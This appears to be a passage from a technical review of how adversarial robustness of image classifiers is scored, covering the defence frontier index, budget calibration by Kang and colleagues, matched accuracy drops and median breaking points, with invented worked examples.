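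The average certified radius can mislead because the radius grows very steeply for images on which the model is already nearly certain. Raising the share of an image's noisy copies that the model classifies correctly from 99% to 99.9% adds about as much radius as raising it from zero to 76%. Sun and colleagues found that training methods with higher average radii did worse on hard images than plain training with noise, and that they could raise the average by discarding hard images during training. Seven of the 13 conference papers in their survey claimed the best result based on the average alone, without improving certified accuracy at every radius. They suggest replacing the average with the full distribution of the share of correctly classified noisy copies, which shows performance on hard images as well as easy ones.

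Numerical results for certified radii do not apply to distances found by attacks, because a certified radius is a guarantee and an attack distance is an estimate. But in both cases, averaging uncapped distances lets a few very robust images make up for many fragile ones.

### The defence frontier

In July 2026 Scionis and colleagues offered a ranking that, in their words, requires no reference ε. They start from a pool of models, attack all of them on the same images, and keep for each image the largest breaking point that any model in the pool achieves:

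d_def(x) = the maximum of d(x; f) over all models f in the pool.

These records describe an imaginary model that is as robust on every image as the best real one. Its robustness curve is the defence frontier. The range of budgets runs from 0 to ε_def, the smallest budget at which the frontier's accuracy is zero. The Defense Optimality Index, or DOI, is then

DOI(f) = (area under f's curve from 0 to ε_def) ÷ (area under the frontier from 0 to ε_def).

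It lies between 0 and 1 for models in the pool, and Scionis and colleagues report it as a percentage. They modelled it on a measure from *AttackBench* (2024) that compares attacks by the same kind of area.

No model in the pool has a breaking point beyond ε_def, so every curve has reached zero by then and the cap never applies. The area under f's curve is therefore f's average breaking point, and the DOI is that average divided by the average of the records. The index still has an upper limit, though users don't have to choose it. The limit is the largest breaking point of any model on any image, so it depends on a single image and a single model.

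An invented pool with four test images makes the consequences concrete. The table gives breaking points in units of 1/255.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model U | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| Model V | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Frontier of U and V | 3 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Model W | 0 | 1 | 1 | 22 | 6 |
| Frontier of U, V and W | 3 | 5 | 6 | 22 | 9 |

With only U and V in the pool, U scores 5/6 = 83% and V scores 4/6 = 67%. Adding W raises the frontier, and the scores drop to 56% and 44% although neither model has changed. The ratio of U's score to V's stays the same because both have the same denominator. W ranks first with 67%, even though a perturbation of 1/255 fools it on three of the four images. W does better than U only at budgets of 10/255 and above. An average capped at 8/255 would rank U first with 4.5, V second with 4 and W last with 2.5.

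Changing the pool changes every score but can't reorder the models already in it, as long as the images and attacks stay the same. Scores from two papers with different pools are not comparable. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the pool and release a fixed one of 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet models. New scores can then be compared with old ones, but the pool will become outdated. A future model that was more robust on average than the fixed pool's frontier could score above 100%, and any part of its curve beyond the pool's ε_def would not count.

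A researcher who wants only the ranking could report the average breaking point, which gives the same order and doesn't depend on the pool. The frontier also shows how close a model comes to the best the pool can do. The best CIFAR-10 model under ℓ∞ scores 87.7%, so picking the best model separately for each image would raise the average breaking point by only about 14%. That same model has a robust accuracy of 66.5% at 8/255 under AutoAttack, slightly below the 67.8% of the next two models in the DOI ranking. Its lead must therefore come from other perturbation sizes, and whether it deserves first place depends on whether those sizes matter to the reader. Under ℓ2, it ranks 16th out of 20.

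### The cost of a whole curve

Risse and colleagues name computing time as a limitation of their proposal, since good curves for large models need attacks that are strong and fast. A rough curve now takes little computation. On three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞, FMN needed on average 14 to 22 queries to come within 10% of the perturbation size it reached after 1,000. But a 10% error can matter where the curve is steep. If an attack overestimated all of P's breaking points by 10%, P's measured accuracy at 8/255 would be about 36% instead of 30%.

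Scionis and colleagues count the forward and backward passes through the model needed to compute an accurate curve. At one budget, AutoAttack took about 200 passes on models it broke immediately and up to 7,566 on the most robust ones. Their own combinations of minimum-norm attacks use a fixed 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes, so the most thorough version yields the entire curve with about 1.6 times the most passes AutoAttack took at a single budget. They had to run AutoAttack at ten budgets per model and interpolate to get a comparable curve.

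They also describe a way to stop early. More passes can only lower a measured curve, because the attack keeps the smallest perturbation it has found. If a new model's curve after 4,000 passes is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, the researcher can reject the new model without running the remaining 8,000 passes. If the curves are close, the researcher resumes the same run.

The savings apply to people who use these combinations, but the figures above leave out the computation needed to choose them. Scionis and colleagues first had to run every attack in their collection on the reference models. All these attacks follow gradients, so the curves may be far too high for defences that hide gradients.

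## The case for setting the smallest and largest budget from how models respond

Ranking models by an average over attack budgets requires choosing a smallest and largest budget. One way is to start the range where the models' accuracy begins to fall and end it where little accuracy is left. The range then includes few budgets that are too small to affect accuracy or so large that almost none remains. The difficulty is deciding which models' accuracy to use.

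Kang and colleagues developed the method in May 2019 to test whether training a model against one type of attack also protects it against others. They could not use the same ε for every attack because the types had no common unit. An ℓ∞ attack changes pixel values, while an elastic attack warps the image by moving pixels, and nobody can say how many pixels of movement equal a brightness change of 8/255. They also tested ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks and a JPEG attack, which limits how much the numbers that encode the image in JPEG compression can change. The models were ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

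The sizes for each attack type double from one step to the next. Sizes for the three ℓp attacks are on a 0 to 255 scale, so an ℓ∞ size of 8 is the familiar 8/255.

| Attack | Smallest ε | Largest ε | Number of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 32 | 6 |
| ℓ2 | 150 | 4,800 | 6 |
| ℓ1 | 9,562.5 | 612,000 | 7 |
| JPEG | 0.03125 | 1 | 6 |
| Elastic | 0.25 | 16 | 7 |

Training against the smallest attack budget should barely reduce accuracy, while the largest budget should greatly reduce accuracy or confuse people.

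### What a badly chosen range does

To show why the choice of smallest and largest budget matters, Kang and colleagues left out their own results for small ℓ1, JPEG and elastic attacks and for large ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. In the remaining results, the ℓ1 attack looked stronger than ℓ∞, ℓ2 and JPEG, and training against any other attack seemed to give almost no protection against the elastic one.

Both impressions came from leaving out the small attack sizes. With those sizes restored, the ℓ1 attack no longer stands out, and training against other attacks does help against weak elastic attacks. The models and attacks were the same in both versions, so a reader of the shorter table could not have spotted the error from its numbers.

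Even if two ranges have comparable ends, the sizes in between may not be comparable, because accuracy can fall quickly near the start of one range and near the end of the other. Kang and colleagues therefore drew only conclusions that would hold however the ε axis was stretched. For example, they compared models trained against ℓ2 attacks at sizes from 300 to 4,800 with models trained against ℓ∞ attacks at sizes from 1 to 16. The ℓ2-trained models were slightly less accurate against ℓ∞ attacks and more accurate against all the others. This was true at every size at which ℓ∞ training helped, so it did not depend on how ℓ∞ sizes relate to attack strength. The same approach would suit many comparisons of architectures, though it often doesn't produce a ranking.

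### Turning the principles into numbers

A follow-up by Kang, Sun and colleagues, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), replaced the loose wording with thresholds and built a score on them. It increased the number of attack types to ten, adding variants of the JPEG attack and three attacks that overlay fog, snow or Gabor noise (a pattern of small wavy patches). The attacker optimises the details of each overlay.

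The thresholds depend on Adversarial Training Accuracy (ATA). ATA(A, ε) is the best accuracy under attack A at size ε that a fixed architecture can reach through adversarial training against A. The architecture is ResNet-50 for ImageNet-100 and ResNet-56 for CIFAR-10. Each training attack has a random size between zero and a maximum, so the typical one is weaker than the maximum, and the best model for size ε has usually trained with a maximum above ε.

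For ImageNet-100 the calibration has four steps:

1. Adversarially train the reference architecture against the attack at sizes that double each time.
2. Take as the minimum the largest size at which the trained model stays within 3 points of the clean accuracy of 87%.
3. Take as the maximum the smallest size that brings the trained model below 25% or makes the images confusing to people.
4. From the sizes between these bounds, choose the six whose ATA values are closest to those of the ℓ∞ attack at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.

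For the Gabor attack, for example, the bounds are 6.25 and 3,200, and doubling from one to the other gives ten candidate sizes: 6.25, 12.5, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400, 800, 1,600 and 3,200. For each of the 210 ways to choose six of the ten, Kang and colleagues pair the six ATA values in order with the six ℓ∞ values and add up the absolute differences. The set with the smallest total, 13.5 points, is 6.25, 12.5, 25, 400, 800 and 1,600. Its differences are 0.6, 2.3, 3.6, 0.7, 4.6 and 1.7 points.

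The large jump from 25 to 400 is there because accuracy falls slowly in between, from 79.8% to 66.2%. If the researchers had simply taken the first six sizes, up to 200, the reference accuracy would have stayed above 66% throughout and the Gabor attack would have looked feeble. (Read strictly, the rule should have ended the range at 1,600, where the ATA is already 14.6%. This did no harm, since the chosen set leaves out 3,200.)

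The table gives the ATA in per cent for five of the attacks, with the calibrated size in brackets.

| Size | ℓ∞ | Gabor | JPEG | Snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε₁ | 84.6 (1) | 84.0 (6.25) | 85.0 (0.062) | 84.0 (0.0625) | 85.8 (128) |
| ε₂ | 82.1 (2) | 79.8 (12.5) | 83.2 (0.125) | 81.1 (0.125) | 83.8 (256) |
| ε₃ | 76.2 (4) | 79.8 (25) | 79.3 (0.25) | 77.7 (0.25) | 79.0 (512) |
| ε₄ | 66.9 (8) | 66.2 (400) | 72.8 (0.5) | 65.6 (2) | 68.4 (2,048) |
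| ε₅ | 40.1 (16) | 44.7 (800) | 34.8 (1) | 59.5 (4) | 67.9 (4,096) |
| ε₆ | 12.9 (32) | 14.6 (1,600) | 1.1 (2) | 41.2 (8) | 64.7 (8,192) |
| Mean | 60.5 | 61.5 | 59.4 | 68.2 | 74.9 |

These accuracies are high partly because the attacks are targeted. Each attack must push an image into one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than pushing it into whichever wrong class is easiest. The accuracies are therefore not directly comparable with AutoAttack scores.

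### Unforeseen Attack Robustness

The score is called Unforeseen Attack Robustness, or UAR. For a model M and an attack type A with calibrated sizes ε₁ to ε₆,

UAR(A, M) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁, M) + … + Acc(A, ε₆, M)] ÷ [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)],

where Acc is the model's accuracy under the attack. A score of 100 means that the model does as well on average as the best reference models, which trained against that very attack. Kang and colleagues expect most scores to be lower when the model has not seen the attack type before.

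The invented ten-class models P and Q can serve as an example if we assume their accuracies came from the same kind of targeted attack. On CIFAR-10, the ATA values for ℓ∞ are 91.0, 87.8, 81.6, 71.3, 46.5 and 23.1, which sum to 401.3. Linear interpolation gives P an accuracy of 87% at 1/255, and its other accuracies are 80, 62, 30 and 4. If both models have fallen to zero accuracy by 32/255, P's accuracies sum to 263, for a UAR of 65.5, and Q's sum to 282, for a UAR of 70.3.

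Against a single attack type, all models, including P and Q, share a denominator, so UAR ranks them by their average accuracy over the six sizes. The denominator matters when a researcher compares or averages scores across attack types, because it stops an attack that is easy to defend against from raising every model's score.

Setting up the method takes far more compute than using it. One adversarial training run on ImageNet-100 took at least 192 GPU-hours, so training once at each of Gabor's ten candidate sizes would take about 1,900. A new defence needs only six evaluations per attack type, at about one GPU-hour each. Kang, Sun and colleagues released the calibrated sizes and the trained ResNet-50 models with their code.

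The wide range also revealed that training against larger ℓ∞ attacks can reduce robustness to other attacks, which a single budget would have hidden. When Kang and colleagues trained models against ℓ∞ attacks of increasing size, the UAR against ℓ∞ kept rising. The average UAR over six other attack types also rose up to a training size of 4/255, but fell from 8/255 onwards. A researcher who tested only with ℓ∞ would have concluded that stronger training was always better.

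### How the spacing weights the score

Two researchers can agree on the smallest and largest budgets and still disagree about which model is more robust. Suppose both test models P and Q at 1/255 and 16/255, and each adds one budget in between. If one adds 2/255, P averages 57.0% and Q 56.7%. If the other adds 4/255, P averages 51.0% and Q 53.3%. Each added budget gives more weight in the average to the part of the curve where it lies.

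Testing at budgets that double each time gives equal weight to every doubling of ε. Three of the six ℓ∞ sizes are at or below 4/255, so that part of the range gets half the weight in the score. The area under the accuracy curve would give it only an eighth, in proportion to its share of the distance from 0 to 32/255. Both weightings are valid, but doubling suits a researcher who has no idea of the attacker's scale, while the area suits one who thinks every budget up to the limit is equally likely.

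Kang and colleagues match ATA values because having too many or too few sizes in one part of the range can make an attack look artificially strong or weak. Matching solves this problem for comparisons between attack types, as in the Gabor case, but it doesn't justify the ℓ∞ sizes, which all the other attacks are matched to. Four of the six ℓ∞ sizes leave the reference models above 66% accuracy, so the scores lean towards mild attacks. This follows from the convention of doubling the size at each step.

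The match is also sometimes poor. The six fog sizes differ from the ℓ∞ reference by 86.8 points in total, against 13.5 for Gabor, because the trained models still reach 64.7% accuracy at the largest fog size. Raising the fog size fourfold, from 2,048 to 8,192, lowers their accuracy by fewer than four points. Kang and colleagues say they are not confident that their optimisation comes close to the worst case for the elastic, fog, Gabor and snow attacks. If an attack is weak, the measured accuracy is too high, and the calibration sets the bounds too large.

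### Whose response should set the bounds?

Kang and colleagues use a reference model trained against the attack. They found that many attacks cause only mild visible distortions against an undefended model but much larger ones against a defended model. An upper bound based on an undefended model would therefore be too low.

But a lower bound set from an adversarially trained model is too high for models without adversarial training. Kang and colleagues scored eight such undefended networks, from the small SqueezeNet to a very large ResNeXt-101. Their clean accuracies ranged from 84.1% to 97.1%, yet against the JPEG attack all eight had a UAR of 1.8 or 1.9. Since the mean ATA for JPEG is 59.4%, a UAR of 1.9 corresponds to an average accuracy of about 1.1%, roughly the chance level for 100 classes. Even if accuracy were zero at every larger size, it could be no higher than 7% at the smallest,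 where the adversarially trained reference model scores 85.0%. So the smallest budget, meant to be nearly harmless, already defeated every undefended network, and the JPEG scores don't show which of them is more robust.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, set the lower bound from the accuracy of an undefended model. They studied common image distortions such as blur, noise and rotation, using a ResNet-18 with 83% clean accuracy on five broad classes from ImageNet. Starting with a tiny distortion, they raised its intensity step by step and set the lower bound where accuracy started to fall. They set the upper bound where the image became visually disturbing to people. For square masks that hide part of the image, the resulting range is 5% to 15% of the image size.

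Laugros and colleagues start the range where an ordinary network begins to fail. Ordinary networks then keep some accuracy at the smallest budgets, but robust ones may lose almost none for several steps. Kang and colleagues start the range where a hardened network begins to fail. A comparison that includes both kinds of network needs the lower start used by Laugros and colleagues and a higher end. Laugros and colleagues used their procedure only for non-adversarial damage. For adversarial attacks, they drew ε at random between 0.01 and 0.1 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, or about 1.3/255 to 12.8/255 on the usual scale.

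Another possibility is to give each model its own range. If we apply the ImageNet-100 thresholds to P and Q, each range starts where the model has lost 3 points and ends where it falls below 25%. P's range runs from about 0.4/255 to 9.5/255, and Q's from 0.75/255 to 13.25/255. Over these ranges P averages 55% and Q 52%, so P appears more robust although Q holds out against larger perturbations. The average goes wrong because the calibration has already absorbed most of the difference between the models. With separate ranges the bounds themselves are the result, and the researcher should report those. (Matching attacks by the accuracy they remove rests on the same idea.)

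Setting the smallest budget from the weakest model in the pool and the largest from the strongest avoids both problems. Kang and colleagues similarly describe the ideal largest size as one that would reduce the accuracy of all models to zero or leave images barely recognisable. For the JPEG attack, this rule would have added sizes well below 0.062. It requires more evaluations, and at many budgets some models would be at their highest or lowest accuracy. The range would also change whenever a new model extended the pool, as scores on the defence frontier do.

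A fixed reference avoids that instability but becomes outdated. The best reference model for CIFAR-10 scored 71.3% at 8/255 under the targeted attack. The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench scores 73.71% at the same budget under AutoAttack, which is normally harder to withstand because it accepts any wrong class. At least at that budget, adversarial training can now do better than the 2019 reference. UAR can rise above 100, so newer models would still get a score, but the largest budget would no longer be where the strongest models fail.

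### When architectures differ greatly

Kang and colleagues recommend keeping the same ATA values for a new model with a different architecture, so that all scores have the same denominator. This is a sensible convention, but it assumes that the budget range found with a ResNet-50 also suits the new architecture.

Later results on the same benchmark suggest that it often doesn't. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rewrote *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) under its old title. (The rewrite carries the original date but cites work from 2023.) It uses full ImageNet, replaces most of the attacks, and drops ATA and UAR. Each attack has three fixed levels, low, medium and high. These are 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 for ℓ∞; 1/255, 3/255 and 6/255 for JPEG; and 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 for elastic. Kaufmann and colleagues searched extensively for the best step size of each attack, but they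 give no accuracy-based rule for the levels. The main score, UA2, is the plain average accuracy over eight attacks at the medium level.

The table shows some of the results as percentages. The wood attack overlays a pattern of rings like wood grain, and the kaleidoscope attack overlays coloured polygons.

| Model | JPEG | Elastic | Wood | Kaleidoscope | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, normal training | 0.0 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
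| ResNet-50, trained against ℓ2 | 39.7 | 11.9 | 19.4 | 0.3 | 13.9 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 0.0 | 39.1 | 34.4 | 16.1 | 19.2 |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained against ℓ∞ | 39.0 | 23.8 | 47.9 | 2.5 | 22.3 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 14.3 | 42.6 | 39.7 | 46.2 | 27.7 |

The normally trained ResNet-50 is at or near the floor on every attack, including the four not shown, where its highest score is 0.9%. An attack level that suits one of the larger models would be useless for testing it. The two ConvNeXt models hit the floor on different attacks despite their related architectures. The adversarially trained one scores 39.0% against JPEG and almost 0% against the kaleidoscope attack, while the other scores 0.0% against JPEG and 16.1% against the kaleidoscope attack. A researcher who calibrated on either model would choose a smaller size for one attack and a larger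 size for the other, which would favour the model not used for calibration on one of the attacks.

Averaging over eight attacks hides this. UA2 separates the models reasonably well because it averages attacks that reduce a model's accuracy to near zero with others that don't. In *Position*, which argues for defences that can adapt to new attacks, Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) describe scoring each model by its worst case over all attacks instead. They consider this more realistic where security matters, since an attacker will keep using whatever works. On that measure, the undefended ConvNeXt scores 0.0% and the adversarially trained one at most 2.5%.

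The argument of Dai and colleagues also applies to budgets. Robust accuracy never rises with ε, so the worst case over a range of budgets is at the largest one, at least against a single attack type. Anyone who accepts this argument needs to justify only the largest budget, not the smallest one or the spacing between budgets. An average over budgets makes sense only if the attacker's limit is unknown or the aim is to compare models in general.

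A different problem with DINOv2 is that a model may not seem to respond to ε at all. Kaufmann and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and two sizes of DINOv2 with PGD at all three ℓ∞ levels, and then with two of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks combined. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the ResNet-50 and the larger DINOv2.

| ε | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
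| ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞, PGD | 46.8 | 38.9 | 23.9 |
| ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞, AutoAttack's two attacks | 43.6 | 33.8 | 18.4 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, PGD | 16.7 | 15.3 | 14.4 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, AutoAttack's two attacks | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Under PGD, DINOv2 loses only 2.3 points when the budget grows fourfold. A researcher who used this curve to find the upper bound would keep raising ε without seeing a collapse. Under the stronger attacks, the collapse has already happened by 2/255. For the ResNet-50, PGD and the stronger attacks give similar curves, so checking only that model would not have revealed the problem. Since the benchmark's other attacks also optimise with PGD, DINOv2's first place in the table may be partly due to the same weakness in PGD. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that future work use AutoAttack for comparison.

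### The informal human judgement

The rules of both Kang and Laugros allow the range of attack sizes to end where the images become too confusing for people. For Kang and colleagues, this limit seems to have mattered most for four of the ten attack types. At the largest calibrated size, the reference models still scored 64.7% against fog, 41.8% against the ℓ1 version of the JPEG attack, 41.2% against snow and 36.1% against the ordinary ℓ1 attack, all well above the 25% threshold. The matching step would have selected larger sizes if they had been available, since the scores for the ℓ∞ reference go down to 12.9%, so the images presumably became too confusing first.

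The test for confusion is the vaguest part of the method. Kang and colleagues do not report a panel of viewers or an error rate that would count as confusion. Laugros and colleagues stop when an image is "visually disturbing", which could happen long before anyone mistakes a dog for a bird. Because each size is double the last, a small disagreement about one image can double or halve the upper bound. The largest ℓ∞ size, 32/255, is four times the RobustBench budget for CIFAR-10, but OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries*, a short public summary of the research, shows a picture attacked at that size that a person can still classify.

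In the rewrite, Kaufmann and colleagues hired raters to choose the right label for each image from a list, or to mark the image as corrupted. Four people rated each image, and the majority answer was correct for 95.4% of clean images and 91.2% of attacked ones. The medium level, taken as a whole, therefore usually leaves the content recognisable.

The average hides a weaker result for Glitch, an attack that greys out the image and shifts its colour channels in horizontal bands. The raters' accuracy fell to 80.2% on Glitch but stayed at 90% or above on each of the other seven attacks. They also marked 16.0% of Glitch images as corrupted or ambiguous, compared with 4.2% of clean images. If attacks should not confuse people, Glitch's medium size of 0.05 is probably too large, and the high level raises it to 0.07. Kaufmann and colleagues designed the study to check the medium level, so its results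 don't establish that the high level is acceptable.

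## The case for matching attacks by the accuracy they remove

Calibrating a whole range of budgets takes many evaluations, and researchers can still dispute the spacing. A simpler use of the same idea is to choose how much accuracy an attack should remove, then adjust ε separately for each model or attack until it removes that much. This practice, called the matched drop, keeps every measurement away from the ceiling and the floor because the researcher sets the accuracy directly.

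### Finding the matching budget

With a fixed-budget attack such as PGD, the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a target, for example half of the model's clean accuracy.
2. Find one budget that leaves accuracy above the target and a larger one that leaves it below. Run a strong attack at the midpoint, keep the half of the interval that contains the target, and repeat. This is a search by bisection.
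3. Rerun the attack at the resulting ε with more steps and restarts. If accuracy falls further, repeat the search with the stronger attack.
4. Report ε together with the last interval, the number of test images and the sampling error.

The invented model P has a clean accuracy of 94%, so the target is half of that, 47%. Bisecting the interval from 0 to 16/255 gives accuracies of 30%, 62%, 46%, 54%, 50% and 48% at budgets of 8/255, 4/255, 6/255, 5/255, 5.5/255 and 5.75/255. Interpolating between the results at 5.75/255 and 6/255 gives a matching budget of about 5.9/255. Q's accuracy falls from 84% on clean inputs to 42% at 9.0/255.

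Six runs are enough because sampling error soon exceeds the width of the interval. Suppose the test set has 1,000 images, of which P classifies 940 correctly when clean. Near the target, the share of those 940 that survive the attack has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and this share falls by about 8.5 points for each extra 1/255 of budget. The 95% confidence interval for P's budget is therefore roughly (5.9 ± 0.4)/255. Q's is (9.0 ± 0.7)/255, which is wider mainly because Q's curve is flatter near the target.

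*Stop Walking in Circles!*, a 2025 paper on reducing the computation PGD needs, notes that an attack gives only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy. The ε at which an attack reaches the target is therefore also an upper bound on the smallest ε that could reach it.

Bisection also assumes that measured accuracy falls as ε grows. True robust accuracy never rises with ε, but measured accuracy can rise if the attack fails at larger budgets. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on classifiers for voting, reports a VGG-16 with a robust accuracy of 0 at 64/255 and 45.3% at 255/255. A search for a 40% target that checked the largest budget first would make the target look unreachable. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) found a similar reversal with FGSM, a single-step attack whose success rate declines when the perturbation is large. The remedy is to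 count a perturbation that fools the model within 4/255 as a success at every larger budget too.

Minimum-norm attacks make the search unnecessary, since one run covers every target. Scionis and colleagues optimise how they divide a total number of passes among several such attacks, so that the combined curve comes as close as possible to that of the whole collection run at full length.

### Comparing attacks at half accuracy

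The best-known use of a matched drop was to compare attacks rather than rank models. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, introduced an attack that starts from an image the model misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the clean image. To compare it with PGD and AdamPGD, a variant with a different update rule, they chose ε for each of six models so that the best attack left roughly 50% accuracy, because differences between attacks are harder to see when accuracy is close to zero or to its clean value.

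The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, that each attack left on 1,000 images when any misclassification counted as a success.

| Model | ε (in 1/255) | PGD | AdamPGD | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | 84 | 60.1 | 53.4 | 49.1 |
| MNIST, provable defence | 38 | 76.5 | 72.5 | 69.5 |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 25.5 | 32.1 | 31.3 | 31.2 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 7.7 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.0 |
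| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, logit pairing | 0.38 | 53.3 | 53.5 | 42.5 |
| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-50 | 0.15 | 51.0 | 50.2 | 37.0 |

The largest ε is 550 times the smallest, so no shared budget could have worked. At ε = 8/255, every attack would almost certainly have reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy to zero, hiding the new attack's 14-point advantage over PGD.

The match was loose. The best attack left between 31.2% and 69.5% accuracy, and the budgets look like round numbers rather than the result of a fine search. This does little harm because the comparison is between attacks in the same row. A bad miss does matter, as happened when the attacks had to produce one particular wrong class. Brendel and colleagues used 0.04 (about 10/255) for the logit-pairing model, and the three attacks left 1.5%, 0.6% and 0.9% accuracy, which is too close to zero to give much evidence about which attack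 is best.

Recent studies also choose attack budgets by how much accuracy they remove, but they don't always aim for the same drop. Shirian and colleagues gave their robust classifiers different pairs of ℓ1 budgets, from 2 and 4 for one CIFAR-10 model to 20 and 255 for an ImageNet model. They interpret the extra budgets only within a model and never pool them across models as a single experiment on low and high budgets. They also don't retune an operating point once a later stage of the study has begun, so later results can't influence the calibration.

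*TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, looks for the ε at which an attack's success rate stops rising. That value varies considerably between models and datasets, so the benchmark uses the most frequent value for each attack throughout, for example 0.3 for PGD and 1 for DeepFool. Each attack then has the same ε across models and datasets, but that ε may be too small for some models and unnecessarily large for others.

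### Fixing the distance or fixing the success rate

An attack's strength can mean the share of images it fools at a given distance or the distance it needs to fool a given share. These measures can lead to opposite conclusions. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks*, plotted success against ℓ2 distance on CIFAR-10 for the basic iterative method (BIM), a close relative of PGD, and for a version of it with momentum. The curves cross near a success rate of 100%, and the momentum version does better before the crossing and the basic one after it.

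As a hypothetical example of the contradiction this produces, suppose attack A fools 70% of images at a distance of 2 and 94% at a distance of 4, while attack B fools 60% and 98%. A researcher who fixes the distance at 2 prefers A. One who fixes the success rate at 96% prefers B, which reaches that rate at about 3.9, while A is still below it at 4.

The two researchers disagree because they compared the attacks at different points on the curves, though, not because one matched distance and the other matched success. If attack A fools more images than B at some distance, A also reaches B's success rate with a smaller distance. The two methods can give different rankings only when they are applied on opposite sides of a point where the curves cross. Matching at 50% success is no less arbitrary than matching at a particular ε, but it guarantees a point where the attacks can differ.

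Wu and colleagues listed 24 attack methods whose papers compared attacks at one or several points. Half of the papers also showed curves, but none summarized them with a number. Wu and colleagues propose a toolkit that computes the area under the success curve over a stated range, using each attack's best settings in each part of the range. Researchers still have to choose the range, as they do when comparing models.

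### Comparing different kinds of damage

Matching is most attractive when perturbations have no common unit, as with the attack types that Kang and colleagues compared. *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness* (Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders, 2020) studies whether training on one kind of perturbed image protects against others. It compares an ℓ∞ attack with six natural perturbations: elastic deformation, a large dot that hides part of the image, Gaussian noise, a wave distortion, reduced colour saturation and blur.

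They took a ResNet-152 pre-trained on ImageNet and adapted it to five datasets, on which its clean accuracy ranged from 81.20% to 94.79%. For each dataset, they adjusted every perturbation until accuracy fell by 10 points. The standard deviation of the drops within any one dataset was at most 0.26 points. This leaves open whether a 10-point drop means the same at 81% clean accuracy as at 95%, and whether the drop should instead be a share of clean accuracy or allow for guessing. They then trained networks on images perturbed at these settings and tested each network on all seven perturbations.

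Adversarial training didn't reduce the accuracy lost to natural perturbations and often increased the loss, sometimes doubling it. Training on natural perturbations did help against the attack, recovering all the lost accuracy on the bird and car datasets and cutting the loss from 10 points to 2 or 3 on two others. When Gulshad and colleagues reduced the attack from ten steps to five and readjusted ε to keep the drop at 10 points, the results changed little except on the bird dataset.

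Laugros and colleagues had found that adversarially trained networks did about as well as standard ones on natural distortions, and that training on distortions gave no protection against attacks. Gulshad and colleagues attribute their different results to standardising the drops in accuracy. That is possible, but the two studies also used different networks, datasets and distortions, and neither isolated the effect of standardising.

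Matching attacks by the accuracy they remove from an undefended network may also have favoured the natural perturbations. A very small adversarial attack is enough to lower such a network's accuracy by 10 points. Lorenz and colleagues found that an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5/255 already changed 23% of an undefended CIFAR-10 network's predictions. The matched ε on that dataset was therefore probably below 1/255, which makes for very mild adversarial training. A randomly placed dot must be conspicuous to do the same harm. The experiment therefore compares adversarial and natural training only at equally harmful settings, not in general.

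### The circularity objection

Robust accuracy can't rank models that have all been attacked until they reach the same accuracy. If the target is instead half of each model's clean accuracy, robust accuracy simply ranks the models by their clean accuracy. P scores 47% at its matched budget and Q scores 42% at its own, so a table of robust accuracies would put P first only because P is better on clean images, even though Q needed a perturbation about 1.5 times as large as P's to lose half of its correct answers.

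The reply is to report the budget instead. The matched ε is then the result, and a larger ε means a more robust model. This measure is closely related to the median breaking point, also called the median minimum perturbation, which is 5.5/255 for P and 7.2/255 for Q. Images that the model misclassifies even without an attack count as zero in this median. Leaving them out gives the budgets at half of clean accuracy, 5.9/255 for P and 9.0/255 for Q. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) ran many attacks on each image, counted the perturbation as infinite when an attack failed, kept the smallest perturbation for each image, and took the median over images.

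*Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) describes a public contest that ranked models in this way on small ImageNet pictures. Attacks could see only a model's predicted class and could query the model up to 1,000 times per image. Each model's score was its median smallest ℓ2 perturbation over the five best attacks, so organisers did not have to pick an ε. If an attack failed to produce an adversarial image, they used the distance to a uniform grey picture as a worst case. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) describes the winning defence and reports that its average ℓ2 distance was 11.41% larger than the runner-up's.

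The winner's margin is given in averages, but the contest scored medians. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) found average and median distances nearly interchangeable for networks trained on points from high-dimensional spheres, because the distances were close together. This may not hold for photographs.

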